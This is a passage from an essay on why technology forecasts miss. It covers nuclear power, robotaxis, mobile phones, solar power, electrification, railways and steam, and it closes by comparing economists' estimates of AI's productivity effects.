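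A single rare event can also shut down a service. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because regulators thought the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

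Waymo kept going, and in February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. That is about 57,000 a day, or 6% of the million a day it had foreseen for the early 2020s. Its weekly rides had grown by about 60% in ten months. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in autumn 2025. Both are real businesses but still tiny beside Uber, which handles more than 30 million trips a day worldwide. Driverless cars therefore look much more like a late technology than a failed one, although rapid growth from a small base doesn't show how widely they will be used.

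The fleet also depends on things Waymo doesn't control. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but many sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests piled up, cars blocked streets, and Waymo paused the service. Unlike a single hesitant human driver, a fleet running the same software can hold up junctions all over a city at once.

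### Mobile phones

According to Reason's *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier*, AT&T asked the consultants McKinsey in 1980 to forecast the size of the mobile phone market. McKinsey predicted 900,000 phones in the United States by 2000, and the actual figure was over 109 million, about 120 times as many. Writers often cite this story to show how wrong experts can be, but Reason gives no source for it, and older accounts disagree about where the number came from.

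In August 1993, the Los Angeles Times article *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion* attributed the 900,000 figure to an unnamed consultant's study, which apparently persuaded AT&T's executives to play down mobile phones in the early 1980s. Sisodia, a business professor writing at about the same time, credited AT&T's Bell Labs. *McCaw/AT&T History*, an unsigned company history, describes the number as a projection that AT&T filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, and that the entrepreneur Craig McCaw found in 1981. In a paper on new telecommunications services, the economist Jerry Hausman (1997) gives a slightly different version, in which AT&T predicted about 1 million subscribers in 1999 and made the prediction when the company was being broken up.

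These accounts could all be partly right, since AT&T might have commissioned a study and then used its figure in a filing. They may also be copied from one another. There is reasonably good evidence that AT&T had a forecast of around 900,000 or a million in the early 1980s. The evidence that McKinsey wrote it is weak, and none of the accounts explains how anyone arrived at the number.

A better-documented forecast was also far too low. In November 1980 the magazine *Electronic Business* printed Motorola's projection of 207,399 wireless phones in ten large American markets in 2000. Time's *Shocker*, which rediscovered the article, says it is unclear whether the figure meant annual sales, cumulative sales or subscribers. Time exaggerates the error by comparing a projection for ten markets with the 109 million users in the whole country, but the error would be very large under any of the three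 meanings.

Analysts still underestimated mobile phones when they had ten years of growth to study. In 1993 they forecast 25 million American subscribers by 1997, according to RCR Wireless' *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn't* (1999). The country had passed 25 million by February 1995, according to the GAO's *Telecommunications* (1995), and Hausman puts the total at 42 million by the end of 1996. In 2018 only 5% of Americans had no mobile phone, according to Gallup's *Misjudging Cellphone Adoption*, and in 2026 nearly every American adult has one.

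Forecasters in 1980 mostly pictured a car phone for business customers, and many early estimates were that only 1 or 2% of people would ever subscribe. The first handheld model cost $3,995, and forecasters did not foresee how far mass production and competition would cut prices. In *Forecasting the mobile communications market*, Tim Kelly of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, examines why forecasts were still too low in the mid-1990s. Kelly describes a second surge of growth from 1993, which came from digital networks in Germany, new competitors in the Philippines and sales to ordinary households in Sweden. Forecasters could not have predicted this surge by fitting a curve to growth in the 1980s. Some people were also starting to buy a mobile phone instead of a landline, so the market was no longer limited to people who wanted an extra phone.

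An earlier forecast for mobile phones had been too optimistic, however. In 1945 the head of the FCC told the *Saturday Evening Post* that millions of citizens would soon be using "handie-talkies". The FCC then refused AT&T's request in 1947 to start developing a cellular system, and spent the 1970s unable to decide who could run one. Hausman estimates that this indecision delayed the service by seven to ten years, during which Scandinavia and Japan began offering it. Mobile phones therefore arrived decades later than predicted in 1945, but went on to far exceed the expectations of 1980.

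### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of mainly rich countries, projected in 2009 that the world's solar capacity would grow from 23 gigawatts to 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that total in 2016, according to a 2024 essay in *The Economist*. By late 2024 capacity had passed 2,000 gigawatts, more than eight times the projection, and it has kept growing since. Even Greenpeace, which had an obvious interest in optimism, projected only 921 gigawatts by 2030.

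The IEA's projection implied that the world would add an average of about 10.5 gigawatts of solar capacity a year. The world added about 17 gigawatts in 2010 and nearly 600 in 2024. The IEA repeated the mistake in later editions, often assuming that annual additions would stay near their latest level, then raising its projections after another record year.

The IEA says these were scenarios based on the policies governments had adopted or announced, not forecasts. This is a fair defence of any single edition, since nobody could have known which subsidies would follow. But the scenarios erred in the same direction for more than a decade, so they would have misled people who used them to plan power stations, whether or not they were called forecasts.

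The main cause was cost. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% each time the world's total installed capacity has doubled. If $x$ is the total capacity, the price $P$ follows

$$P(x) = P_0 \left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-b}, \qquad 2^{-b} = 0.8$$

Going from 23 to 244 gigawatts takes about 3.4 doublings, which would cut the price by a little over half. Going from 23 to 2,000 takes about 6.4 doublings, which would cut it by about three quarters, and the actual price fell even further. A forecaster who expects too few panels will therefore also expect too high a price, and the high price will seem to justify the low forecast. Subsidies, especially in Germany, and huge factories in China started a cycle in which more sales lowered the price and the lower price brought more sales.

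Capacity figures overstate solar power's impact, because panels produce nothing at night. Over a year, a gigawatt of panels generates roughly a sixth as much electricity as a gigawatt of American reactors. Solar power still supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, far more than the IEA expected.

### What separates the shortfalls from the surprises

| | Nuclear power | Driverless cars | Mobile phones | Solar power |
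|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost trend | Rose | Sensors became cheaper, but the service stayed expensive | Fell quickly | Fell by about 20% per doubling of capacity |
| Unit size | About a gigawatt, taking years to build | One car, plus depots and remote staff in each city | One handset, on a network that operators could extend mast by mast | One panel |
| Regulation | Licence for each plant, with rules that tightened during construction | Local permits that officials can suspend | Long wait for radio frequencies, then rapid growth | Mostly light, with subsidies |
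| Cost of an error | Possibly a disaster | Injury or death | A dropped call | A little lost electricity |
| Dependence on other systems | Electricity demand, finance and waste disposal | Traffic lights, road layouts and other drivers | Existing telephone network, which gave the first subscribers people to call | Electricity grid, and storage as solar's share grows |

The harm an error can do probably matters so much because it determines whether a company can improve a product while selling it. Early mobile phones were poor products. One manager remembered the portable model as the size of a large lunch bucket, and customers thought they had to stand still to make a call. Companies could sell these phones anyway and use the income to improve them. Nobody can sell a reactor or a driverless car that works only most of the time, so its makers have to pay to fix rare failures before they have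 many customers.

Small units also help, because manufacturers can improve with each one they build. The American nuclear industry has finished somewhat more than a hundred reactors in its history, while phone manufacturers could make that many handsets in an hour. The EIA noted in April 2026 that several companies were designing small reactors to try to lower capital costs. But small units are not enough, since driverless cars are far smaller than power stations and still arrived later than forecast.

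Regulation separates the cases less clearly. The FCC held up mobile phones for years, yet they spread rapidly once it had issued licences. Delaying the start of a technology has a different effect from raising the cost of every new unit, as nuclear safety rules did.

A forecaster who extends a cost trend must first choose the right one. IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* warns against expecting the whole economy to improve like computer chips. It says chips improve by 46% a year, which multiplies performance by 44 in a decade, while energy and transport mostly improve by 1.5 to 3% a year, which adds about a third in a decade at best. Solar panels supply energy, but they are made of semiconductors, and their costs fell more like those of electronics. A forecaster who grouped them with power stations would have missed this, although the essay itself lists solar cells among the products that benefited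 from progress in chips.

AI agents resemble mobile phones and solar panels in that their price is falling quickly and customers can buy them one at a time. Epoch AI, a research institute, found in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance with a language model had been falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. A firm can try one agent on one job, and copying the software costs almost nothing. Rodney Brooks observed in MIT Technology Review that many ordinary cars sold in 2017 would still be on the road in 2040, which limits how fast driverless cars can replace them. Agents that work entirely on existing computers don't have to wait for old equipment to be replaced.

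In other ways agents resemble driverless cars. They act on their own, so they must handle many different rare situations, and thousands of copies can make the same mistake at once. They also depend on passwords, records and websites designed for human users. The harm from an error varies greatly from one job to another. If an agent drafts a program and a programmer tests it, a mistake may waste a few minutes, but an agent that sends payments or changes a patient's prescription can do serious harm before anyone notices. A single forecast for "AI agents" is therefore likely to be wrong for many uses, and safety may limit adoption much more in some uses than in others.

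These four cases illustrate why forecasts miss, but they can't show how often forecasts are too high or too low. They were chosen to include two shortfalls and two surprises, and all four are famous because the errors were so large. Adding more cases could easily tilt the balance either way. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* names computers, cars and railways as other technologies that spread more widely than people expected, and Kahn and Wiener's list would supply plenty of failures. Four cases are also too few to separate the causes. Costs fell quickly in the two technologies whose failures did little harm and not in the two whose failures were dangerous, so the comparison can't show whether cost or safety mattered more. To find out, someone would have to rate a long list of technologies on both features and then wait to see how they turned out.

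## Why do useful technologies take decades to change an economy?

American factories were using electric motors by 1883, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Computers followed a similar course about a century later. Firms got the full benefit of each technology only after they had also invested in the new equipment, skills, procedures and organisation it needed. These complementary investments took much longer than buying the motors or computers.

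The economic historian Paul David made this comparison famous in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. He observed that 1900 was about as far from Edison's light bulb and first power stations as 1990 was from the first memory chips and microprocessors. By David's figures, which Pethokoukis (2023) repeats in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3% of American homes had electric light at the turn of the century, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery.

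The motors' share then rose to about 25% in 1909, 55% in 1919 and 82% in 1929, going by the horsepower figures Atack and Bateman compiled in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*. Productivity rose later and more abruptly. According to David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, manufacturing output per unit of capital and labour grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

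### Rebuilding the factory

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains what happened in between, using reports from engineers and factory managers of the time. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the building, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory.

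At first, factory owners simply replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts, leaving the factory floor unchanged.

During the 1890s some factories began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. A firm could switch off one department without stopping the others, and typically used 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so even a 25% saving cut total costs by less than 1%. Owners who thought of electricity only as a cheaper way to turn a shaft had little to gain from it.

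The large gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved shorter distances. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafts, which made buildings cheaper and left room for overhead cranes. Manufacturers who had made the change often reported 20 or 30% more output with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers, according to a 1901 summary by the engineer F. B. Crocker. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as the old system.

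### Why owners waited

Engineers knew this in 1901, but most factories took another twenty years to act. David and Wright's main explanation is that the old factories still worked, so replacing them didn't pay.

Suppose a steam-powered factory spends \$90 on wages, materials, fuel and repairs for each unit it makes. A new electric factory would spend \$75 on these, plus \$20 a unit to cover the building and equipment, for a total of \$95. If a new steam factory also costs \$20 a unit to build, someone starting a business compares \$110 with \$95 and chooses electricity. An owner who already has a steam factory compares \$90 with \$95 and keeps it, even though electricity would cut running costs by \$15 a unit. That owner will rebuild only when the old factory wears out, or when cheaper electricity or credit brings the electric factory's total cost below \$90 a unit.

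David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that the real price of electricity fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, but by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Large regional power stations were replacing factories' own small generators, partly because utilities had largely escaped regulation by town governments. Firms then built many new plants in the 1920s, when conditions favoured investment. They also needed architects and engineers who could design electric factories, a skill learned mostly by building them.

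*Gains from factory electrification* (2025) tests this account on individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Factories that electrified raised productivity and output relative to those that did not. Those near hydroelectric plants were more likely to electrify, and the study traces the delays to power transmission and financial markets, obstacles outside the factory that owners could do little about.

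Even without any of these obstacles, the largest effect on productivity growth would not come early. Let $s$ be the share of output that firms make with a new method, and suppose that the method cuts the cost of a unit by a fraction $g$. If the old cost is 1, the average cost is $1-gs$, and productivity grows at the rate

$$\frac{g\,\dot{s}}{1-gs}$$

where $\dot{s}$ is the yearly increase in $s$. New methods usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, fastest around the halfway mark and slowly again at the end. The numerator is therefore largest when $s$ is one half, and since the denominator is still shrinking at that point, productivity growth peaks a little later. American factories passed the halfway mark just before the surge of the 1920s.

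### How much of the surge was electricity?

Electrification coincided with other changes in American industry. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. That gave firms a strong reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. Ford's assembly methods were also spreading. David estimated in 1990 that the growth of small electric motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration. In later work, he and Wright attribute the acceleration to electricity and the new labour market together.

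The economist Richard Langlois is more doubtful, noting that productivity growth in the 1920s was spread broadly across sectors (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 4323*, 2023). He thinks America's tolerance for "creative destruction", in which new firms and methods replace old ones, might be a better explanation than any specific technology. David and Wright also stress that the surge was broad, with productivity growth accelerating in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, but they take this as a sign of a technology that every factory could use.

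Two facts favour electricity as the explanation for the surge, though the surge's breadth alone can't settle the disagreement. Productivity rose by about 76% over the decade in manufacturing, compared with 22% in the private economy as a whole and 14% in farming. Within manufacturing, the industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital. A general tolerance for change would not obviously produce either pattern. High wages and easy investment probably contributed a good deal too, and without them the surge might have been smaller or come later.

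### Computers and Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a New York Times book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had been buying computers for decades, yet David reports that total factor productivity grew by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989, compared with about 1.4% from 1929 to 1966. Economists came to call this Solow's paradox.

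Errors in measuring inflation could explain at most part of the productivity slowdown. An official commission had concluded that the American consumer price index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year, which would make real output seem to grow too slowly. But even if that whole error had begun in 1966, which David considers extremely dubious, correcting it would raise productivity growth to only about 1.1% a year, still below its rate before the slowdown.

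Another explanation was that firms had fewer computers than Solow's remark implied. David cites estimates that computers provided 0.56% of the services of all business equipment in 1979 and 4.9% in 1985. By this measure, the American economy of the late 1980s was about as far along in adopting computers as its factories had been in adopting electricity in 1900.

Firms had also installed computers much as mill owners had first installed motors. Many used personal computers as terminals for the mainframes they already had, so they paid for two systems without changing how anyone worked. Owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price, with much of the money going to support and the time staff spent learning to use it.

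Researchers who compared individual firms faced a different puzzle, which was that computers seemed to earn implausibly high returns. Most of the excess disappeared when they accounted for staff skills, training and reorganisation. Firms that did well with computers had therefore also spent heavily on their staff and on reorganising, as factory owners had when they rebuilt their plants around small motors.

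The economist Jack Triplett objected that computer prices had fallen so much faster than electricity prices that electrification was no guide to the effects of computers. David disputed the price comparison, but his better reply was that the speed of change depended on how hard it was to alter everything around the new machine, not on the machine's price. A cheaper processor, for example, does little to help an insurance company redesign its claims department faster.

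Events soon seemed to vindicate David. Output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5% a year from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, then by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues, 2024), written entirely by employees of Google or its parent company, credits information technology with a key role in this rise, which it says helped to resolve the paradox.

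Growth in output per hour then fell back to about 1.3% a year over the following decade, although computers, networks and phones kept improving. The ten years of faster growth had left output per hour about 14% higher than it would have been at the earlier rate. That is a large gain, but the faster growth was temporary. A forecast that extended the trend of 2000 would have greatly overestimated growth over the next fifteen years.

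### The productivity J-curve

David had suggested that national accounts miss much of what firms spend on learning to use a new technology. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, turned this idea into a model. It has three steps:

1. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology diverts people and equipment from making products to redesigning procedures, training staff and writing software. Statisticians count the cost of this work, but often not the valuable asset it creates. Measured productivity therefore falls below true productivity.
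2. Once the firm has finished most of the work, its people return to making products, and the new procedures help them make more. Measured output rises quickly.
3. Statisticians attribute the whole increase to higher productivity, because the procedures were never on their list of the firm's capital. Measured productivity now grows faster than true productivity and can rise above it.

On a graph the path looks roughly like a letter J, with a dip and then a longer climb.

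Suppose a firm uses 100 units of labour and equipment each year to make 100 units of product. For one year, it uses 10 of those units of input to redesign its procedures, which creates an asset worth 10 units. Afterwards, it makes 106 units of product a year from the same labour and equipment, plus 4 units' worth of services from the new procedures. Measured productivity is product divided by labour and equipment, while true productivity also counts the asset as output and its services as input.

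| | Labour and equipment | Products | New asset (uncounted) | Services of the asset (uncounted) | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| During the redesign | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Afterwards | 100 | 106 | 0 | 4 | 1.06 | 1.02 |

Measurement errors make productivity appear to fall by 10% and then rise by almost 18%, when it was actually flat and then rose by 2%.

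In the redesign year, though, nobody could tell from the official figures alone whether the project would succeed. If the new procedures turned out to be useless, measured productivity would still be 0.90 that year, but it would then only return to 1.00. A dip in measured productivity can therefore be the start of a J-curve or the result of a wasted investment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the model to the United States and estimated that true total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Most of the continuing effect came from software. In 2018, they also found a similar effect from AI that was small but growing.

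These estimates depend heavily on share prices, because the economists infer the value of firms' uncounted assets from how much investors will pay for the firms. A high share price may reflect well-trained staff and good procedures, but it may also reflect a monopoly or a bubble.

Even if the estimates are right, they explain little of the slowdown after 2004. By these estimates, the gap widened from 11.3% to 15.9% over thirteen years, so the official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. Growth in output per hour had fallen by about 1.5 points. Uncounted investment can explain at most about a fifth of that fall, because the official figures had also understated growth before 2004. Syverson (2022), in slides also titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, reported that productivity growth had slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 mostly rich countries, so the cause is unlikely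 to be specific to American firms or statistics.

The estimates also don't show the second half of the J for computing. If firms had finished investing and were mainly benefiting from what they had built, the gap should have been closing by 2017, but it was still widening. That phase may still come, or firms may have to replace their software and retrain their staff so often that they never stop investing.

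### First use and intensive use

Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag varied greatly. They adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. It found that the average lag was 41 years and that lags had declined.

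The 45-year average is easy to misuse in a forecast. It includes many poor countries that technologies reached late, so it probably overstates the delay in the country that invents a technology. But it only measures the time until a country adopts the technology, and any large effect on the economy can come decades after that. American factories were using electric motors within two years of Edison's first power stations, but their productivity surge came almost forty years later.

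Comin and Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), separate the date when a technology arrives from how intensively people use it afterwards. They assume that the use of a technology follows a similar curve in every country, except that each country can shift the curve in two ways. In simplified form, use at time $t$ is

$$y(t) = f(t-D) + v$$

where $f$ is the common curve, $D$ is the delay in years and $v$ is the country's intensity of use. A country with a large $D$ follows the same path as the others, only later. A country with a low $v$ stays below them however long it waits.

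They found that over two centuries, poor countries narrowed their delay behind rich ones in adopting technologies, but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. *How do new technologies diffuse* estimates that developing countries use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. For example, a country may have had tractors for almost as long as its neighbours but still do most of its farm work by hand.

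Likewise, the early shortfall in Amara's law may come from either a large $D$ or a low $v$.

Some critics dispute that adoption lags have shortened. *Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating*, from the American think tank ITIF, points out that some old technologies spread very fast. Radio went from 10% of American households in 1925 to 68% a decade later, and television reached half of homes within eight years of going on sale. The telephone spread more slowly, partly because most Americans were too poor to buy one. Lags may also look shorter than they are because the newest technologies haven't existed long enough for anyone to observe long ones. For example, no country can yet have taken fifty years to adopt a technology that is only thirty years old.

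Radio and television also needed very little complementary investment. A family could buy a radio and listen to it the same evening, while factories in the same decade had to rebuild before they benefited from electricity. How much a buyer has to change may therefore predict the delay better than the year of invention does. Shorter lags in first use don't necessarily mean that firms now reorganise faster.

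### Late or small?

The need for complementary investment is a good explanation of why early forecasts disappoint, but it is a reason to expect a late impact, not a small one. Electricity eventually mattered a great deal, so it doesn't support the argument that a new technology will never matter much.

The opposite mistake, waiting indefinitely for a technology to pay off, is at least as common. David's article gave believers in a disappointing technology a respectable reason to keep waiting, and he later warned against using it that way. He wrote that it had been legitimate in 1990 to say it was too soon to be disappointed in computers, but that this did not mean productivity must eventually surge. Firms can also spend years on "blind alleys" that they later abandon. Even a very successful technology may never produce a surge. Steam power spread through industry so gradually, over more than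 a century, that it caused no sudden acceleration in productivity.

A slow start is weak evidence because both successes and failures tend to have one. Suppose that 20% of promising technologies eventually transform the economy, that 90% of those start slowly, and that 95% of the rest do too. After a slow start, the chance that a technology will be transformative is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 19\%$$

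The slow start has barely changed the odds in either direction.

Better evidence comes from the few firms that have already reorganised. In 1901 national statistics showed no sign of the gains electricity would bring, but manufacturers who had put a motor on each machine were already reporting 20 or 30% more output. Researchers also found high returns in firms that used computers while economists were still puzzling over Solow's remark. Such reports should be discounted somewhat, since engineers and salesmen had reasons to publicise the best results, and the first firms to adopt a technology are often those it suits best. But if firms that have reorganised around a technology gain little from it, there is little reason to expect larger gains when others follow.

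## Why can a large technical advance raise output by only a little?

The need for complementary investment explains why a technology's impact may come late, but the impact can also be small, even after everyone has adopted the technology and learned to use it well. An economy's gain depends on what share of its total costs the technology affects, and on how much cheaper the technology is than the best alternative. The work the technology can't do also limits the gain, however good it becomes at everything else.

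### What American railways saved

Until the 1960s, historians generally assumed that railways had transformed the American economy. The economist Robert Fogel objected that wide use doesn't prove great value. If railways had been only slightly cheaper than canals, and otherwise just as good, every shipper would have switched to them and the country would have gained almost nothing. In *Social savings*, Leunig (2010) explains the measure Fogel invented to settle this and the long debate that followed.

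The "social saving" of railways is the extra amount that society would have had to pay to ship the same goods between the same places without them:

$$\text{social saving} = (P_0 - P_1) \times Q_1$$

Here $P_0$ is the price of transport by the next best means, $P_1$ is the price by rail, and $Q_1$ is the amount the railways actually carried.

How much a new technology raises output depends heavily on the next best alternative. Fogel calculated that the railways of 1890 would have saved Americans more than a third of national income if the only alternative had been wagons. But Americans also had canals, and compared with these, railways saved only about 1% of national income on shipments of farm products between regions.

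In a 1964 book, Fogel added shipments within regions, where the alternative to rail was often a wagon. He used detailed maps to work out where Americans could profitably have built another 5,000 miles of canals, and he left out crops from land that nobody would have farmed without a railway. With these adjustments, the saving on shipments within regions could be as low as 0.8% of gross national product (GNP), a measure close to national income. Without the adjustments, and after a rough extension to all other freight, the total saving was at most 4.7% of GNP. That total, which excludes passengers, was about one year's economic growth at the time.

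Some critics thought the estimate was too high, and others thought it was too low. Boyd and Walton pointed out that people would have shipped less if transport had cost more, so the formula overstates the benefit. If a 1% rise in price cuts shipments by about 1%, Fogel's figure for farm products falls by 28%. Fogel accepted this. He had wanted an upper limit because he was trying to prove that railways were not indispensable.

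Paul David, the historian of electrification, thought the true benefit might be ten times larger, because cheap transport lets other industries grow and cut their costs. He gave no examples, but Leunig cites the mail-order company Sears, whose 1897 catalogue offered perhaps 40,000 products. A business of that size needed fast, reliable delivery across the country, which canals could not provide.

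Later estimates have mostly been higher. Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck (2016) calculated how losing the railways would have changed each county's access to markets. They put the annual loss to farming at about 3% of GNP, moderately more than Fogel's comparable figure. Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg (2024) studied manufacturing and estimated that American productivity in 1890 would have been roughly a quarter lower without railways. They found that in many counties an extra worker or machine produced goods worth much more than it cost, so when railways helped firms there expand, the country gained far more than it saved on freight.

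Fogel's 4.7% therefore no longer looks like a safe upper limit. The estimate of a quarter is less certain than it sounds because it depends on how well economists can measure those gaps between value and cost from old census returns. But Fogel's point that the gain from railways depends on the next best means of transport has held up well. John Coatsworth estimated that in Mexico, which had few navigable rivers and almost no canals, the savings on freight from railways in 1910 were worth at least a quarter of national income.

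### Steam in Britain

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) estimates how many percentage points a year steam added to the growth of British output per worker.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
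| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but in 1830 steam still supplied no more power than water, and engines made up only about 1.5% of Britain's capital. Watt's engines burned about 12.5 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour. High-pressure engines had cut this to 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century, and steam made little difference to growth until then.

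Even then, large technical improvements saved modest sums. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell by half, from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. British engines supplied about 9.7 million horsepower by 1910, so the lower cost saved about £38 million a year. That was 1.8% of GDP, and spread over forty years it added only 0.05% a year to productivity.

Crafts's figures imply that steam's small yearly gains added up to a rise of about 29% in output per worker over the whole 150 years. That includes the effect of the money invested in engines, railways and ships, which investors could have put into something else. Counting only total factor productivity, as Fogel would have, reduces the gain to about 12%.

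Crafts reports that computers and communications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to American growth in output per worker between 1974 and 1990, more than steam added to Britain's in any period. Yet economists in those years were wondering why computers had done so little, a puzzle known as Solow's paradox. Crafts suggests that people's high expectations may be the real puzzle.

### Hulten's theorem

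In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a general rule that covers calculations of this kind. When one activity becomes slightly more productive, productivity in the whole economy rises by approximately

$$\frac{\Delta \text{TFP}}{\text{TFP}} \approx \text{share of costs affected} \times \text{average saving on those costs}$$

where TFP is total factor productivity. If trucking accounts for 3% of an economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, productivity rises by about 0.3%. It makes no difference whether the saving comes from a brilliant invention or from better tyres.

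In an efficient economy, firms have already moved workers and machines to wherever they are worth most, so an hour of work that a new machine frees is worth about as much elsewhere as it cost in its old job. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's estimate for railways is much larger than Fogel's because they did not assume that the economy was efficient.

### Two forecasts for AI

The economist Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025), a paper he released in 2024. To estimate the productivity gain, he multiplied the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on each. He expected AI to affect about 4.6% of tasks over ten years and to cut their cost by about 14%, which would raise productivity by only about 0.7% over the decade.

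*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) used the same formula and got an estimate ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs to the two estimates. The first two rows of this table multiply to give the share of tasks affected, and the next two give the saving.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could help with, by value | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
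| Share of those for which using AI would pay | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Acemoglu's estimate depends most on the share of tasks AI could help with. Raising that share alone from 20% to 60% would triple the estimate to 2%, while changing only the saving on labour costs would bring it to about 1%.

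Aghion and Bunel's case is also weakest here. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a task-by-task assessment of whether a language model could save a lot of time. The 60% comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. It is not a share of GDP, though Aghion and Bunel think the GDP share would be similar. A job may require many abilities that AI has and still consist largely of tasks that AI can't do.

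Aghion and Bunel have a better argument about the share of tasks for which AI would be cost-effective. Acemoglu took his figure of 23% from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) at the costs of the time, so in effect he assumed that AI would get no cheaper for ten years. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50%. If costs halved every year, the share would be about 80%, according to the computer vision study.

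By 2026, both forecasts' assumptions about the technology look conservative. The price of a given level of language-model performance has fallen much faster than 22% a year, and AI can do many tasks that it could not do in 2023, when most of the studies behind these assumptions came out. The estimates of labour savings also come from studies of how much faster people worked with an AI assistant. In one, customer-service workers became about 25% more productive. An AI agent that does the whole job can save much more labour, if nobody has to spend long checking its work.

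The effect on output has been slower to appear. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, found that most American firms used AI lightly or not at all. AI's effect on national productivity seemed small so far, and the paper attributed a recent rise in productivity growth mainly to older causes. These findings don't yet favour Acemoglu's forecast over Aghion and Bunel's, because the two differ by about 0.6 percentage points a year and productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next. The uncounted investment behind the productivity J-curve could also be hiding some of the gain.

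*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, offers newer inputs. In its modest scenario, AI raises total factor productivity by 0.7% in six years, the same gain Acemoglu estimated over ten. The gain is 3.1% in the substantial scenario and 13.4% in the extreme one. GDP grows by more than productivity because firms also invest in more equipment. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% larger in the three scenarios than it would have been without AI.

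These are scenarios, not forecasts, and several of the economists work for a company that sells AI. Still, the scenarios show that much the same formula can give a gain too small to notice or one that would transform the economy, so quoting the theorem settles very little until people agree on the inputs.

### Bottlenecks

Most work consists of several steps that depend on each other. *AI Economics* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who learns to draft documents twice as fast but still has to meet clients, wait for reviews and appear in court on the appointed day. The steps that have not improved are bottlenecks, which Jones and Tonetti (2026) call "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future AI*.

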